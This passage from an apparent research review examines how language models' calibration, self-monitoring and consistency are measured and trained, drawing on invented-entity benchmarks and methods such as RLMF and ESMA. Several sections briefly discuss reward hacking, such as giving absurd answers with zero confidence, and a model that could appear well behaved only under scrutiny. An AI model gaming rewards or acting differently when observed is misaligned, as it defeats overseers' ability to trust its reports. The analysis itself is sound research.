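If every answer about an invented entity is wrong, accuracy is zero at every level of confidence. The gap in each bin then equals the average confidence in that bin, so ECE equals the overall average confidence, whatever bins the researcher chooses. AUROC is undefined because there are no right answers to compare with the wrong ones. Questions about invented entities alone can show that a model is overconfident, but they can't measure its self-monitoring.

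Testing a model only on real questions can miss its overconfidence about invented entities. Suppose two models each answer 100 real questions, getting 80 right, and 100 questions about invented entities. Model E reports 80% confidence in every answer, while Model F reports 80% on the real questions and 10% on the invented ones.

| Questions | Accuracy | ECE, model E | AUROC, model E | ECE, model F | AUROC, model F |
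|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 80% | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Invented | 0% | 0.8 | undefined | 0.1 | undefined |
| Both together | 40% | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.92 |

On the real questions, the two models look identical and perfectly calibrated. The invented questions show that E reports 80% confidence by default. The combined ECE of 0.4 is harder to interpret because it depends on the proportion of invented questions. If one question in ten were invented, E's ECE would be 0.08. Combined scores therefore aren't comparable between studies that use different proportions.

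A combined AUROC can also mislead. F's excellent score of 0.92 comes entirely from separating questions about invented entities from questions about real ones. F gives the same confidence to the 20 real questions it gets wrong as to the 80 it gets right. It is therefore best to report the AUROC for the real questions separately from the ability to tell real entities from invented ones.

All of this assumes the model gives a substantive answer, such as the name of someone who signed the treaty. Its answer might instead be that the Treaty of Valmora does not exist. If its confidence in that answer is 95%, its calibration gap is 5 points when the researcher marks the answer right and 95 points when the researcher marks it wrong.

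Before answering, a model that recognises the treaty as invented could sensibly report 95% confidence, because it expects to say correctly that the treaty doesn't exist, or 0%, because no name can be right. The prompt therefore has to specify what counts as a correct answer. It could ask for the probability of naming a genuine signatory and add that this is zero if the treaty doesn't exist, or it could state that a correct denial earns full marks. Under the second rule, some responses to questions about invented entities can be right, so AUROC may be defined, but high confidence before answering no longer distinguishes a model that was fooled from one that was not. Either instruction warns the model that some entities may be invented, so the control questions about real entities need the same wording. Denying that a real but obscure treaty exists is wrong under both rules.

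A reply of "I don't know" needs its own category, since it neither invents a fact nor denies that the treaty exists. It may also come without a confidence figure. *ClimateX* (2023) asked models how confident human experts would be in various statements, and included nonsensical sentences as a check. GPT-3.5 Turbo declined to give a confidence level for 57% of the nonsensical sentences and GPT-4 for 25%. Command-XL always gave one.

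Excluding abstentions from the ECE can hide good behaviour. Suppose a model abstains on 90 of 100 questions about invented entities and answers the other ten wrongly with 80% confidence. Its ECE over those ten is 0.8, the same as that of a model that answers all 100 wrongly with 80% confidence. Reports should therefore always give the number of abstentions next to the ECE.

The treatment of abstentions may also affect a striking result about confidence in invented facts. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (Mason and Anand, 2026) reports that four open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters were most confident when making things up. AUROC for stated confidence was between 0.28 and 0.36, so wrong answers tended to have higher confidence than right ones.

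The test had 100 questions with known answers and 100 without, but the second group included future events and made-up citations as well as invented entities. Its accuracy measure counts an abstention on an unanswerable question as correct. If the AUROCs use the same grading, a model that says "I don't know" and reports low confidence is graded as correct with low confidence. Enough of these answers could push AUROC below 0.5 even if the model were no more confident in its fabrications than in its facts. Mason and Anand also say that confidence peaked on plausible fabrications, so the grading may not explain the whole result. The finding needs to be replicated using only invented entities and scoring abstentions separately.

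### How often models answer anyway

PhantomBench records whether a model abstains but not how confident it is, so it measures control rather than calibration. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classifies each response as an abstention or not, and the hallucination rate is the share of responses that are not abstentions.

Jung and Gonen tested six open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters on the full set. The average hallucination rate was 33.4% when they asked what a concept meant and 16.2% when they asked whether it existed. Rates by model ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B, with Qwen 2.5 7B at 9.1%.

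They also tested other models on smaller subsets. The table gives hallucination rates for some of these models on about 1,000 invented terms, grouped by what the question asked.

| Model | Existence | Meaning | Date | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% | 0.9% | 3.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.6% | 10.9% | 5.6% | 6.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% | 69.3% | 85.3% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4.1% | 54.8% | 55.0% | 72.7% |
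| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.8% | 35.0% | 2.3% | 15.8% |

Jung and Gonen suggest that models are more likely to make something up when a question presumes that the concept exists. This fits the results for Gemma and GPT-OSS, which hallucinated much more often on every question that made this assumption. But Llama hallucinated less often when asked about a concept's date or place than when asked directly whether the concept existed, even though questions about dates and places also presume that it exists.

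The wording of the terms may explain part of the difference. A model can guess what "levamisole dermatitis" means from its parts, but the parts do not contain a date. Jung and Gonen make the related point that questions about meaning allow a wider range of plausible answers. The pattern was different for invented entities such as conferences and battles. Gemini 2.5 Pro hallucinated in 29.3% of its responses about whether these existed and 28.6% of its responses about what they referred to.

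The rates still show that models give conflicting responses about the same term. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted only 2.8% of the terms as real when asked directly, but explained the meaning of 35.0%. For at least 32% of the terms, then, it explained the term in one conversation but did not confirm in another that it existed. Some of these explanations may be reasonable guesses at what an unestablished phrase means, but giving the phrase a date or place of discovery is harder to excuse.

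Larger models were not reliably better. Llama 3 70B explained 50.9% of the terms, compared with 26.4% for the 8-billion-parameter version. In the Qwen 3 family, the rate fell from 22.8% in the smallest model to 8.0% in the 14-billion-parameter one, then rose to 13.7% at 32 billion. Specialist training had mixed effects. A medical version of Gemma hallucinated much less often than the general version on medical terms (47% versus 90%), but medical and legal versions of Mistral hallucinated more than the original.

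GPT-OSS did better when it reasoned for longer. Its rate for meaning fell from 54.8% with low reasoning effort to 41.0% with medium. But Jung and Gonen count only responses in which the model reached an answer, and longer reasoning hit the length limit more often. If the model was more likely to hit the limit on terms it would have explained, excluding those responses accounts for part of the improvement.

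A model can achieve a low hallucination rate by abstaining on every question, so a low rate isn't necessarily a sign of good judgement. Jung and Gonen therefore asked the same questions about common real concepts. Most models abstained much more often on the invented concepts, so they had some ability to tell the two kinds apart. However, the models that abstained most on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on real ones. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B owe part of their good results to this general caution. Researchers need questions about real concepts to separate such caution (bias) from the ability to tell real concepts from invented ones (sensitivity).

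Rare real concepts are a stricter control. Jung and Gonen calculated abstention rates for 64 combinations of model, question type and subset. The rates for invented concepts correlated more strongly with those for rare concepts (0.755) than with those for common ones (0.322). They conclude that invented concepts can stand in for rare ones in studies of how models handle unfamiliar subjects.

This similarity is partly a reason for caution when using abstention to test self-monitoring. If a model abstains just as often on a rare real disease as on an invented one, it may be reacting only to unfamiliarity. That would be reasonable if it knew nothing about either disease, but not if it could have answered the question about the real one. The correlation can't be used to distinguish these cases because it compares average rates, which rise and fall together whenever some models or question types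 lead to more abstention overall.

Abstentions can also be inaccurate. Jung and Gonen read 64 of them and found that 11 (17%) contained false information about related subjects. Their definition of abstention also includes replies that say a concept has no known date but still treat it as real. Such a reply avoids giving a false date but leaves the user believing that the concept exists.

The models tested in PhantomBench are no longer the newest, and many commercial assistants now search the web before answering. Jung and Gonen noticed that searching often helps a model abstain, because the search finds no trace of the invented concept. Researchers measuring what a model can tell about its own knowledge should therefore turn search off.

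### How invented statements affect judgements about real facts

Researchers who mix questions about real and invented entities in one test also have to consider whether one kind affects the responses to the other. Two relevant studies of belief stability examine whether a model continues to accept a true statement when that statement is combined with others.

In the earlier study, from November 2025, Dies and colleagues asked 21 open models whether statements about cities, medicines and word meanings, such as the true statement that Surat is in India, were true, false or neither. They then repeated the questions with 100 other statements at the start of the prompt. These were either invented, like the statement that Norminsk is in "Jamoates", or about well-known fiction. The table shows the share of true statements that the median model called true at first but not after the other statements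 were added.

| Statements at the start of the prompt | Cities | Word meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Invented, with spelling like real statements | 51% | 49% |
| Invented, with spelling like fictional statements | 53% | 67% |
| Fictional | 27% | 34% |
| Fictional, and true within the story | 17% | 29% |

The invented statements therefore disrupted the models' judgements more than the fictional ones did. The difference was smaller for medicines. Dies and colleagues link the disruption to familiarity, since the models' token probabilities indicated that the invented statements were the least familiar. Results were similar with 20 or 50 statements instead of 100.

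A model that changes its response may still believe that Surat is in India. After a hundred sentences about places that don't exist, it might reasonably conclude that the exercise is about an imaginary world and choose "neither true nor false". Famous fiction may cause less confusion because the model recognises it and keeps it separate from real geography. The result depends on the whole prompt as well as on the fact being tested.

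Dies and colleagues also trained a probe to recognise true statements from a model's activations, then retrained it with the invented or fictional statements labelled as true. The retrained probe rejected less than 8% of the true statements it had accepted before, and less than 2% of those about cities. Only the labels used to train the probe changed. The models processed the true statements separately from the others, so their activations for the true statements could not change. The result therefore doesn't show that the models' inner beliefs were stable while their answers changed.

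The later study, *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026), tests each belief against other statements that the model does not reject. A model may strongly accept that Oslo is in Norway and also find it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden. Its belief that Oslo is in Norway is then more fragile than its belief that Paris is in France, even if it gives both beliefs the same probability.

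To measure a belief's stability, the researchers use a probe to sort statements into true, false and neither. They then combine the belief P with each statement x that the probe did not class as false, in the form "Given x, P". The stability of P is the share of these combinations in which its probability stays above a threshold, set at the lowest probability of any statement the probe classed as true. If P's probability stays above the threshold in 88 of 100 combinations, its stability is 0.88.

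Across 12 models, the median stability was 0.88 for cities, 0.74 for word meanings and 0.71 for medicines. A belief's probability alone explained less than half of the variation in its stability. The researchers then challenged the models repeatedly in conversation. Among beliefs with similar probabilities, the less stable ones shifted more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject.

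Both studies have a practical lesson for researchers who measure the confidence a model states in its own answers, though neither study measures this itself. A long run of invented names in one conversation could change how a model responds to the control questions about real entities that follow, so researchers should put each question in a separate conversation.

### A proposed test before and after review

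A search of preprints found no study in which models answered questions about invented entities and stated their confidence before and after a review. The closest is Kale's analysis of hallucinated answers, but there the models were answering ordinary questions and did the inventing themselves. A combined test is therefore still a proposal, although researchers have tried most of its parts separately.

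The test would use at least three sets of questions built from the same templates, about famous real entities, obscure real ones and invented ones. The obscure and invented names should sound equally plausible. The researcher would use Kale's three prompts, but to limit ownership bias, the last one would present the answer as the user's. Both confidence prompts should include a statement that no answer can be right if the entity doesn't exist. The researcher would record denials and other abstentions in their own columns.

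The most useful comparison is between questions about invented entities and questions about obscure real ones that the model answers correctly. Both kinds of entity should be unfamiliar to the model, but it has information about only the real ones. The table gives made-up averages for five possible results.

| Invented, before and after | Obscure and right, before and after | Likely explanation |
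|---|---|---|
| 70%, 70% | 70%, 70% | Confidence follows familiarity, and the review adds nothing |
| 70%, 20% | 70%, 70% | The review reveals that the model has no knowledge to draw on |
| 70%, 20% | 70%, 20% | The review lowers confidence in everything unfamiliar |
| 70%, 90% | 70%, 75% | Writing a fluent answer creates false certainty |
| 10%, 10% | 70%, 70% | The model recognises the invented entity from the question |

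A test with only questions about invented entities would not distinguish the second row from the third, because ECE on the invented set falls from 0.7 to 0.2 in both. Only in the second row has the model become better at judging what it knows. The two rows differ in the average revision on the obscure right answers minus the average revision on the invented set, which is 50 points in the second row and zero in the third.

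A consistent model can show a large fall in confidence on the invented set. The rule against predictable drift applies to average confidence across all the questions that the model can't yet tell apart. Suppose half of 200 entities are invented, and a model can't tell which from the questions alone. If it would get 80% of the real ones right, it should give 40% confidence to every question before answering. If it then learns from the review which are real, it should move to 80% on those and to zero on the others. Its confidence on the invented set falls by 40 points, but its average across all 200 questions stays at 40%.

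The example also shows that the right confidence before answering depends on how many questions about invented entities the model expects. In ordinary use, few people ask about treaties that never existed, so a model has some reason to assume the treaty is real. The prompt could state the proportion of test questions that are about invented entities. If it doesn't, moderate overconfidence before answering is a less serious fault than confidence that remains high after the model has tried to recall the facts and reviewed the result.

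Abstentions could distort the comparison. Suppose a model is asked 100 questions about invented entities. It averages 60% confidence before answering, abstains on 70, and averages 80% after review on the 30 it answers. If it had started at an average of 85% on those 30, its confidence in them fell by 5 points, even though the overall average rose by 20. The researcher should calculate revisions only for questions that have both figures, and report the others separately.

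The test would not need to be very large. If revisions vary with a standard deviation of 25 points, and each of the two sets has 300 questions, the difference between their average revisions will have a standard error of about 2 points. The test would then usually detect a true difference of 6 points or more. Finding 300 obscure questions that a model answers correctly may take more work than inventing 300 names. In Kale's July study of real questions, the gains from answering were small, so designing the test to detect only large effects would be unwise.

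Even when the sets are well matched, if a model correctly answers a question about an obscure real entity, that entity's name probably appeared in its training data, while the invented name did not. The model might therefore be recognising the name rather than judging whether it can answer the question.

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, suggest a way round this. They train models on fictional facts, so that questions about invented entities have right answers, and then test whether the models can tell what they have learned. A researcher could use this method to teach a model who signed one invented treaty but only where another was signed, with both names appearing equally often in the training text. If the model is then more confident in naming the signatory of the first treaty, familiarity with the name cannot explain the difference.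 The researcher would have to confirm that the model had learned the facts, and allow for Fu and colleagues' finding that teaching models new facts often left their judgements of what they could answer out of date.

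## What training on one measure does to the others

If calibration, self-monitoring and self-consistency all came from one ability, training a model on one of them should improve the others. Several research teams have measured more than one of the three before and after training. Most wanted to improve confidence estimates rather than compare abilities, but their results can still be used to test this prediction.

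### How reinforcement learning affects calibration

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a scoring procedure gives each one a reward, and training makes the kinds of answer that earned high rewards more likely. Companies use it to turn text predictors into assistants and to improve their reasoning, but it can damage calibration. Kadavath and colleagues saw this in their model trained on human preferences, and *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites two later studies in which calibration got worse after reinforcement learning.

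One proposed cause is that reward models give confident answers higher scores. A reward model is a second model that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers, then scores new answers in their place. If people tend to prefer the more confident answer, the reward model will learn this preference, and training will make the assistant sound more confident whether or not it is right.

A reward for correctness alone has a similar weakness, so reward models can't be the whole explanation. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns 0, guessing never lowers the model's reward, and stated confidence doesn't affect it. Training then does nothing to discourage the model from claiming 99% confidence every time.

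In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B with rewards for several things, including correctness and calibration. Its average accuracy on ten test sets rose from 31% to 39%, but its Brier score worsened from 0.33 to 0.51. This Brier score uses answer agreement as the measure of confidence, so the change suggests the model had begun to repeat its wrong answers more consistently. For comparison, a model that gave one fixed answer to each question and got 39% right would score 0.61. When the researchers used the same rewards with a different selection of training questions, the Brier score instead improved to 0.20.

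Reinforcement learning can also reward calibration directly. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward based on the logarithmic scoring rule. In its standard form, the rule gives ln(p) for a right answer with stated confidence p, and ln(1 − p) for a wrong one. Overstating or understating confidence lowers the expected reward. A model with a 70% chance of being right can expect −0.61 if it says 70%, −0.69 if it says 50% and −1.39 if it says 99%.

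If training rewards a model only for stating accurate confidence but can also change its answers, the model could get the highest possible reward by giving an absurd answer and stating 0% confidence in it. Training methods that change both answers and confidence therefore usually reward correctness as well.

### Learning confidence from answer agreement

Training a model to estimate its own accuracy normally takes many graded answers. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* describes EliCal, a two-stage method that needs fewer. It trains a model to estimate its chance of being right before it answers.

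In the first stage, the researchers sample 20 answers to each question and also record the answer the model gives when it always picks the most likely token. The training target is the share of samples that agree with this last answer. Computing it doesn't require knowing the right answer, so the researchers can use all of their roughly 568,000 training questions. In the second stage, they continue training on about 1,000 questions with graded answers, where the target is the share of samples that are right.

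EliCal leaves the model's answers and original weights unchanged. It adds small trainable components and an output that computes a confidence score from the activations at the end of the question. This score doesn't appear in the model's text, so EliCal shows what the activations contain rather than the confidence the model would report to a user.

With 1,000 graded questions, EliCal reached about 98% of the score that training on all the grades achieved. On MMLU, which was not part of the training data, it also did better than training on grades alone. EliCal reduces the amount of grading but doesn't save computing, since its first stage needs more than 11 million sampled answers.

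This division of labour fits the distinction between sensitivity and bias. Agreement is already sensitive, since it separates many right answers from wrong ones, but it is biased, since models agree with themselves more often than they are right. A thousand grades may be enough to correct the bias, because learning that 90% agreement usually means 70% accuracy takes far less information than learning which of half a million answers are wrong.

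### Ratings that improve and comparisons that don't

EliCal adds a separate output for confidence. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*, instead train models to state their confidence. Like EliCal, they start from answer agreement, but they convert it to a confidence figure before training. If answers with 90% agreement are right 70% of the time, the model learns to give a confidence of about 70% for such questions. They add a little random noise to the targets so that the model doesn't just memorise a few fixed figures.

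Researchers trained GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 70B on two tasks. In one, the model answers a question and rates its confidence. In the other, it sees two questions, picks the one it is more likely to get right, and then answers both. The table shows how training on each task changed GPT-4.1 mini's confidence ratings on single questions. The first three rows show results on new questions from the training datasets, and the rest show results on datasets the model had not trained on.

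| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC before | AUROC after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| Ratings | GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.04 |
| Ratings | TriviaQA | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Ratings | TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Ratings | MetaMedQA (medicine) | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
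| Ratings | LegalBench (law) | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Comparisons | TruthfulQA | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Comparisons | MetaMedQA | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Comparisons | LegalBench | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.27 |

On familiar datasets, training on ratings greatly improved both calibration and self-monitoring. Accuracy stayed about the same, so the higher AUROCs don't come from the questions getting easier for the model. However, the ECE before training was unusually bad, at 0.75. An overconfident model with that ECE got at most a quarter of the questions right, which is very low for GPT-4.1 mini on school mathematics, presumably because it had to answer without writing out its working.

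The gains were much smaller on unfamiliar datasets. On TruthfulQA, AUROC improved from 0.67 to 0.73, while ECE worsened from 0.10 to 0.18. The change in ECE was not statistically significant, but it has a plausible explanation. TruthfulQA's questions cover popular misconceptions, which a model is likely to repeat every time. A model that has learned to base its confidence on agreement among its answers will place too much confidence in them.

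Training on comparisons barely improved ratings. None of the AUROCs improved, and ECE improved significantly only on LegalBench. Training on ratings did not improve comparisons either. Steyvers and colleagues had reasoned that if both tasks draw on the same underlying sense of confidence, training on one should help with the other. Both tasks test whether the model can tell questions it gets right from those it gets wrong, so a difference between calibration and self-monitoring can't explain the failure. The models seem to have learned to produce a particular kind of report.

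Timing is another possible explanation, because a model rates its confidence along with its answer but compares two questions before answering either. A researcher could separate the effects of timing and format by asking for single ratings before the answer.

Training on ratings and comparisons together worked best. AUROC reached 0.76 on TruthfulQA and 0.79 on MetaMedQA, compared with 0.73 and 0.75 after training on ratings alone. So training on comparisons can improve ratings, but only if the model is also trained on ratings.

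### Training yes-or-no self-assessment

Park and colleagues train models to answer yes or no when asked whether they know the answer to a question. They ask for the answer itself in a separate prompt, so the model can't say yes just to be consistent with an answer it has already given.

The method, ESMA, is an evolution strategy. It makes many copies of the model and adds small random changes to the weights of each. Every copy answers a set of trivia questions and says yes or no to whether it knows each answer. For each question, a copy gets 1 point for a right answer and 1 point if its yes or no correctly indicates whether its answer was right. ESMA then shifts the model's weights towards the changes that earned the most points and repeats the cycle. The point for a right answer closes the loophole described above, because a model rewarded only for matching could answer everything wrongly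 and always say no.

Park and colleagues chose an evolution strategy because, they argue, ordinary gradient-based training can't connect two separate prompts. It may not be the only option, since Pres and colleagues describe how reinforcement learning could use a reward that depends on several outputs.

The main score is a version of d′ in which the hit rate is the share of correctly answered questions on which the model said yes, and the false-alarm rate is the share of incorrectly answered questions on which it said yes. The table shows the results on TriviaQA.

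| Model | d′ before | d′ after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | "Yes" before | "Yes" after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.20 | 0.93 | 42.9% | 41.9% | 53.8% | 37.9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.29 | 1.02 | 35.7% | 51.2% | 18.2% | 51.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.64 | 0.94 | 50.4% | 60.7% | 36.2% | 67.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.04 | 0.92 | 46.5% | 55.6% | 19.1% | 53.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.20 | 0.89 | 53.7% | 55.6% | 14.6% | 58.1% |

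The published figures for Qwen2.5 3B imply that before training, the model claimed to know the answer to about 23% of the questions it got right and 15% of those it got wrong. After training, these rates rose to about 71% and 31%. This is a real gain in sensitivity, but the model still often claimed to know the answer to questions it got wrong.

Training also reduced bias. Before training, four of the five models said yes much less often than they were right, and the other said yes too often. The gap between the share of yes replies and accuracy was 11 to 39 percentage points, and training reduced it to 7 or less. This is unsurprising, because ESMA rewards replies that match whether the model is right, and a model that says yes far too rarely loses some of that reward. ESMA therefore doesn't train self-monitoring alone, even though d′ measures it separately from bias.

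Accuracy also rose in four models, by as much as 15 points, although Park and colleagues rewarded correct answers only to preserve existing knowledge. Accuracy may have risen because the models learned to give short answers in the form the grader expected. Better accuracy doesn't explain the better self-assessment, since the smallest Qwen model's d′ rose from 0.20 to 0.93 while its accuracy fell slightly.

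After training, the small models' d′ was about as high as that of GPT-5.2 (0.94) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.95). This comparison is limited because the commercial models got 85% and 93% of the questions right, so they had far fewer errors to detect, probably on harder questions.

Park and colleagues also report that self-assessment improved for fictional facts that the models had learned beforehand, although ESMA training included no questions about those facts. This suggests that the models did not simply memorise which trivia questions they could answer.

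### Matching stated confidence to agreement

Liu and colleagues train models for faithful calibration, which means that a model's expressed confidence matches how much its answers agree with each other. They call their method reinforcement learning with metacognitive feedback (RLMF).

For each training question, the model writes several responses and gives a confidence figure after every sentence. Each sentence is compared with the other responses to measure how much they agree with it. The reward combines faithfulness, correctness, calibration to the truth and use of the right format. As in ordinary reinforcement learning, training favours responses with above-average reward for that question.

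RLMF adds a judgement about the confidence figures themselves. The model has to predict what share of its sentences have a confidence figure within 0.10 of their agreement, and the accuracy of this prediction is

Z = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)²

If a response is more faithful than average, the method multiplies its advantage in faithfulness by 1 + Z, so these responses count for more when the model judged itself accurately. The effect is mild. A model that predicts 90% when the true share is 50% still has a Z of 0.84 and a multiplier of 1.84, compared with 2 for a perfect prediction.

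The researchers trained on 2,000 questions from PopQA. In some runs, they chose the questions at random. In others, the model had rated how well its wording matched its confidence on each question, and they used the 1,000 questions with the highest ratings and the 1,000 with the lowest. The table gives averages over ten test sets. Faithfulness runs from 0 to 1, and the Brier score again compares agreement with correctness.

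| Model and training | Questions | Faithfulness | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | – | 0.60 | 31% | 0.33 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | Random | 0.65 | 39% | 0.51 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | Selected | 0.77 | 40% | 0.20 |
| RLMF | Random | 0.80 | 41% | 0.23 |
| RLMF | Selected | 0.84 | 41% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3 8B, untrained | – | 0.54 | 55% | 0.31 |
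| Ordinary reinforcement learning | Selected | 0.51 | 59% | 0.26 |
| RLMF | Random | 0.76 | 23% | 0.18 |
| RLMF | Selected | 0.83 | 57% | 0.19 |

RLMF produced the most faithful version of both models. Its scores were similar at every level of agreement, so the models were not just giving a moderate figure for everything. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5, which were prompted to be more faithful but not trained with RLMF, scored 0.70 and 0.61. Liu and colleagues say RLMF improves on ordinary reinforcement learning by up to 63%. That figure comes from Qwen, which ordinary reinforcement learning made slightly less faithful. For Llama, with the same selected questions, the improvement was 9%.

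Faithfulness and calibration to the truth did not always improve together. With the selected questions, switching Llama from ordinary reinforcement learning to RLMF raised its faithfulness from 0.77 to 0.84 but worsened its Brier score from 0.20 to 0.26. Because this Brier score depends only on the model's answers, the change also shows that RLMF altered those answers, not just the model's stated confidence. A model can close a gap between 95% confidence and 20% agreement either by lowering its stated confidence or by starting to give the same answer every time.

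The Qwen run with random questions shows the risk of relying on one score. Its Brier score of about 0.18 is the best in the table, but the model's accuracy fell from 55% to 23%. At that accuracy, a model that gave every answer 23% confidence would also score about 0.18.

Rewarding good self-judgement alone was also harmful. When Liu and colleagues replaced the reward for faithfulness with one for accurate predictions, Llama's faithfulness reached 0.71 but its accuracy dropped to 21%. They point out that a model could exploit such a reward by giving badly matched confidence figures and correctly predicting that they are bad.

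RLMF is sensitive to its settings. Replacing the multiplier 1 + Z with 2 + Z lowered Llama's faithfulness from 0.84 to 0.76 and its accuracy from 41% to 22%. Changing the margin for a faithful sentence from 0.10 to 0.05 lowered faithfulness to 0.74 and accuracy to 28%. The method's success may therefore depend on both the self-judgements and how strongly the training favours faithful responses.

### What a model learns when it predicts its own accuracy

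A model trained on graded answers might learn to assess its own knowledge, or just which topics it tends to do well on. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, try to distinguish these possibilities by comparing trained confidence with two quantities that are usually correlated.

They use multiple-choice questions, for which they can read the probability of each option directly. Accuracy is the probability that the model gives to the right option. Output consistency is how concentrated the probabilities are on any option, right or wrong:

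consistency = 1 − H ÷ log M

H is the entropy of the probabilities and M is the number of options. The score is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if one option has all the probability. Suppose a model gives Sydney 97% and Canberra and two other cities 1% each. Its consistency is 0.88, but its accuracy is 0.01. Questions like this one, where the model is reliably wrong, show whether its confidence follows consistency or accuracy.

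The study trained ten open models, each with an added probe, to predict their accuracy before answering. The questions covered academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic, and the test questions came from different topics than the training questions. The models' stated confidence before training had a correlation of 0.04 with accuracy, compared with 0.73 for the probes' predictions after training. Some of this improvement may come from measuring confidence with a probe instead of asking the model to state it, since Kale's probes also did better than stated confidence.

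On medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence correlated more closely with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). It was far too high on many questions that the model reliably got wrong, and it never fell below 25%, the chance of guessing one of four options correctly. In arithmetic, confidence correlated more closely with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to how closely the test questions resembled the training questions. The arithmetic topics were very similar, while a medical model might be trained on other specialties and then tested on ophthalmology. When models trained on arithmetic were tested on medicine or academic subjects, their confidence also followed consistency. At the level of individual questions, confidence followed accuracy on the questions most like the training data and shifted towards consistency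 as the resemblance decreased.

Models began to track consistency early in training and accuracy only later. When the researchers attached the probe halfway through the network, its output still tracked consistency but mostly stopped tracking accuracy. This means the probe's consistency signal doesn't simply come from the final output probabilities.

Yax and colleagues describe the use of consistency as first-person metacognition because it depends on the model's own state. They compare the other signal to what an outside observer could learn by watching the model succeed and fail on similar questions. This second signal tracks the truth better but doesn't transfer, and on their view it involves less self-knowledge.

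The evidence doesn't fully support the label "first-person". A question that spreads out one model's probabilities may also spread out other models' probabilities, in which case consistency would partly reflect the shared sense of difficulty that Moran and Whiting found. It would help to test whether each model's confidence follows its own consistency more closely than it follows another model's. The study also covers only multiple-choice questions answered without reasoning.

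The result helps explain why EliCal needs so few grades. If the part of accuracy training that carries over to new topics is mostly consistency, a model can learn most of it without grades. The result also implies that all the methods that start from agreement can teach a model to be less sure when its answers vary, but probably not to notice a mistake it makes every time.

### The case for training self-consistency itself

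Pres and colleagues argue that developers should train for self-consistency directly. Standard training scores each output separately, so it can miss failures that are visible only when outputs are compared. For example, if a model agrees with a left-wing user in one conversation and a right-wing user in another, each reply may look reasonable on its own even though the user's opinion changed the answer.

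Their proposal is to score groups of outputs. For two related prompts, a consistency function φ gives 0 if the replies fit together and −1 if they conflict. Training then maximises

ordinary objective + λ × average φ

where λ sets how much consistency matters. The same formula covers many aims, depending on what counts as fitting together. Replies to two wordings of a question should match, and a model that learns a new fact should reject statements that contradict it. Pres and colleagues argue that checking whether two replies conflict is much easier than writing a correct one, so another language model can often do it without an answer key.

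Calibration is one of their examples. It compares stated confidence with the results of repeated answers. They note that, unlike their other examples, it requires someone to supply the right answers.

Consistency training that doesn't use correct answers can make a model consistently wrong. Suppose a model asked for Australia's capital says Canberra with probability p and Sydney otherwise. Two independent answers conflict with probability 2p(1 − p), so the average φ is −2p(1 − p). At p = 0.6, this is −0.48. It reaches its maximum of 0 when the model always gives the same answer, whether Canberra or Sydney. Training on φ alone pushes p up if it starts above 0.5 and down if it starts below, so the model ends up repeating whichever answer it already preferred.

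Consistency training can make both accuracy and confidence worse. For example, a model might answer 100 questions, each with two possible answers. On each of 60 questions it gives the right answer 90% of the time, and on each of the other 40 it does so 40% of the time, so its accuracy is 70%. Agreement is 90% on the first group and 60% on the second, which helps identify the harder questions. After perfect consistency training, the model always gives its most common answer, so it gets the first 60 right and the other 40 wrong. Accuracy falls to 60%, and agreement rises to 100% on every question, so it no longer identifies the harder ones. If the model states 100% confidence in every answer, its confidence is perfectly faithful to its consistency but 40 points too high. Methods such as EliCal would then have no variation in agreement to learn from.

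Pres and colleagues warn that a model trained for consistency could avoid contradicting itself by giving only cautious, empty answers, or could follow a coherent but undesirable policy, such as appearing well behaved whenever it is under scrutiny. They also cite a study in which consistency training amplified sycophancy in models built for the experiment. They therefore recommend keeping the ordinary objective, or limiting how far training can move the model from its original behaviour. They don't argue for perfect consistency, and they accept that too much could make a model rigid.

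The ordinary training objective protects against consistent errors only where it includes reliable answers. Where it doesn't, developers could use a sample of graded questions to count how many the model gets wrong in nearly every attempt, before and after training. If that number rises while the model contradicts itself less, the training is making the model repeat its mistakes more consistently.

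## What the measures can and cannot show about honesty

A model that learns to repeat its mistakes consistently becomes less reliable, but not obviously less honest. To count calibration and self-consistency as measures of honesty, one needs an argument like this:

1. An honest model reports its state of knowledge accurately.
2. A stated confidence figure is a report of the model's state of knowledge.
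3. A figure that doesn't match how often the model is right is an inaccurate report. If a model gives two different figures for the same answer, at least one of them is inaccurate.
4. Miscalibration and inconsistency therefore count against a model's honesty.

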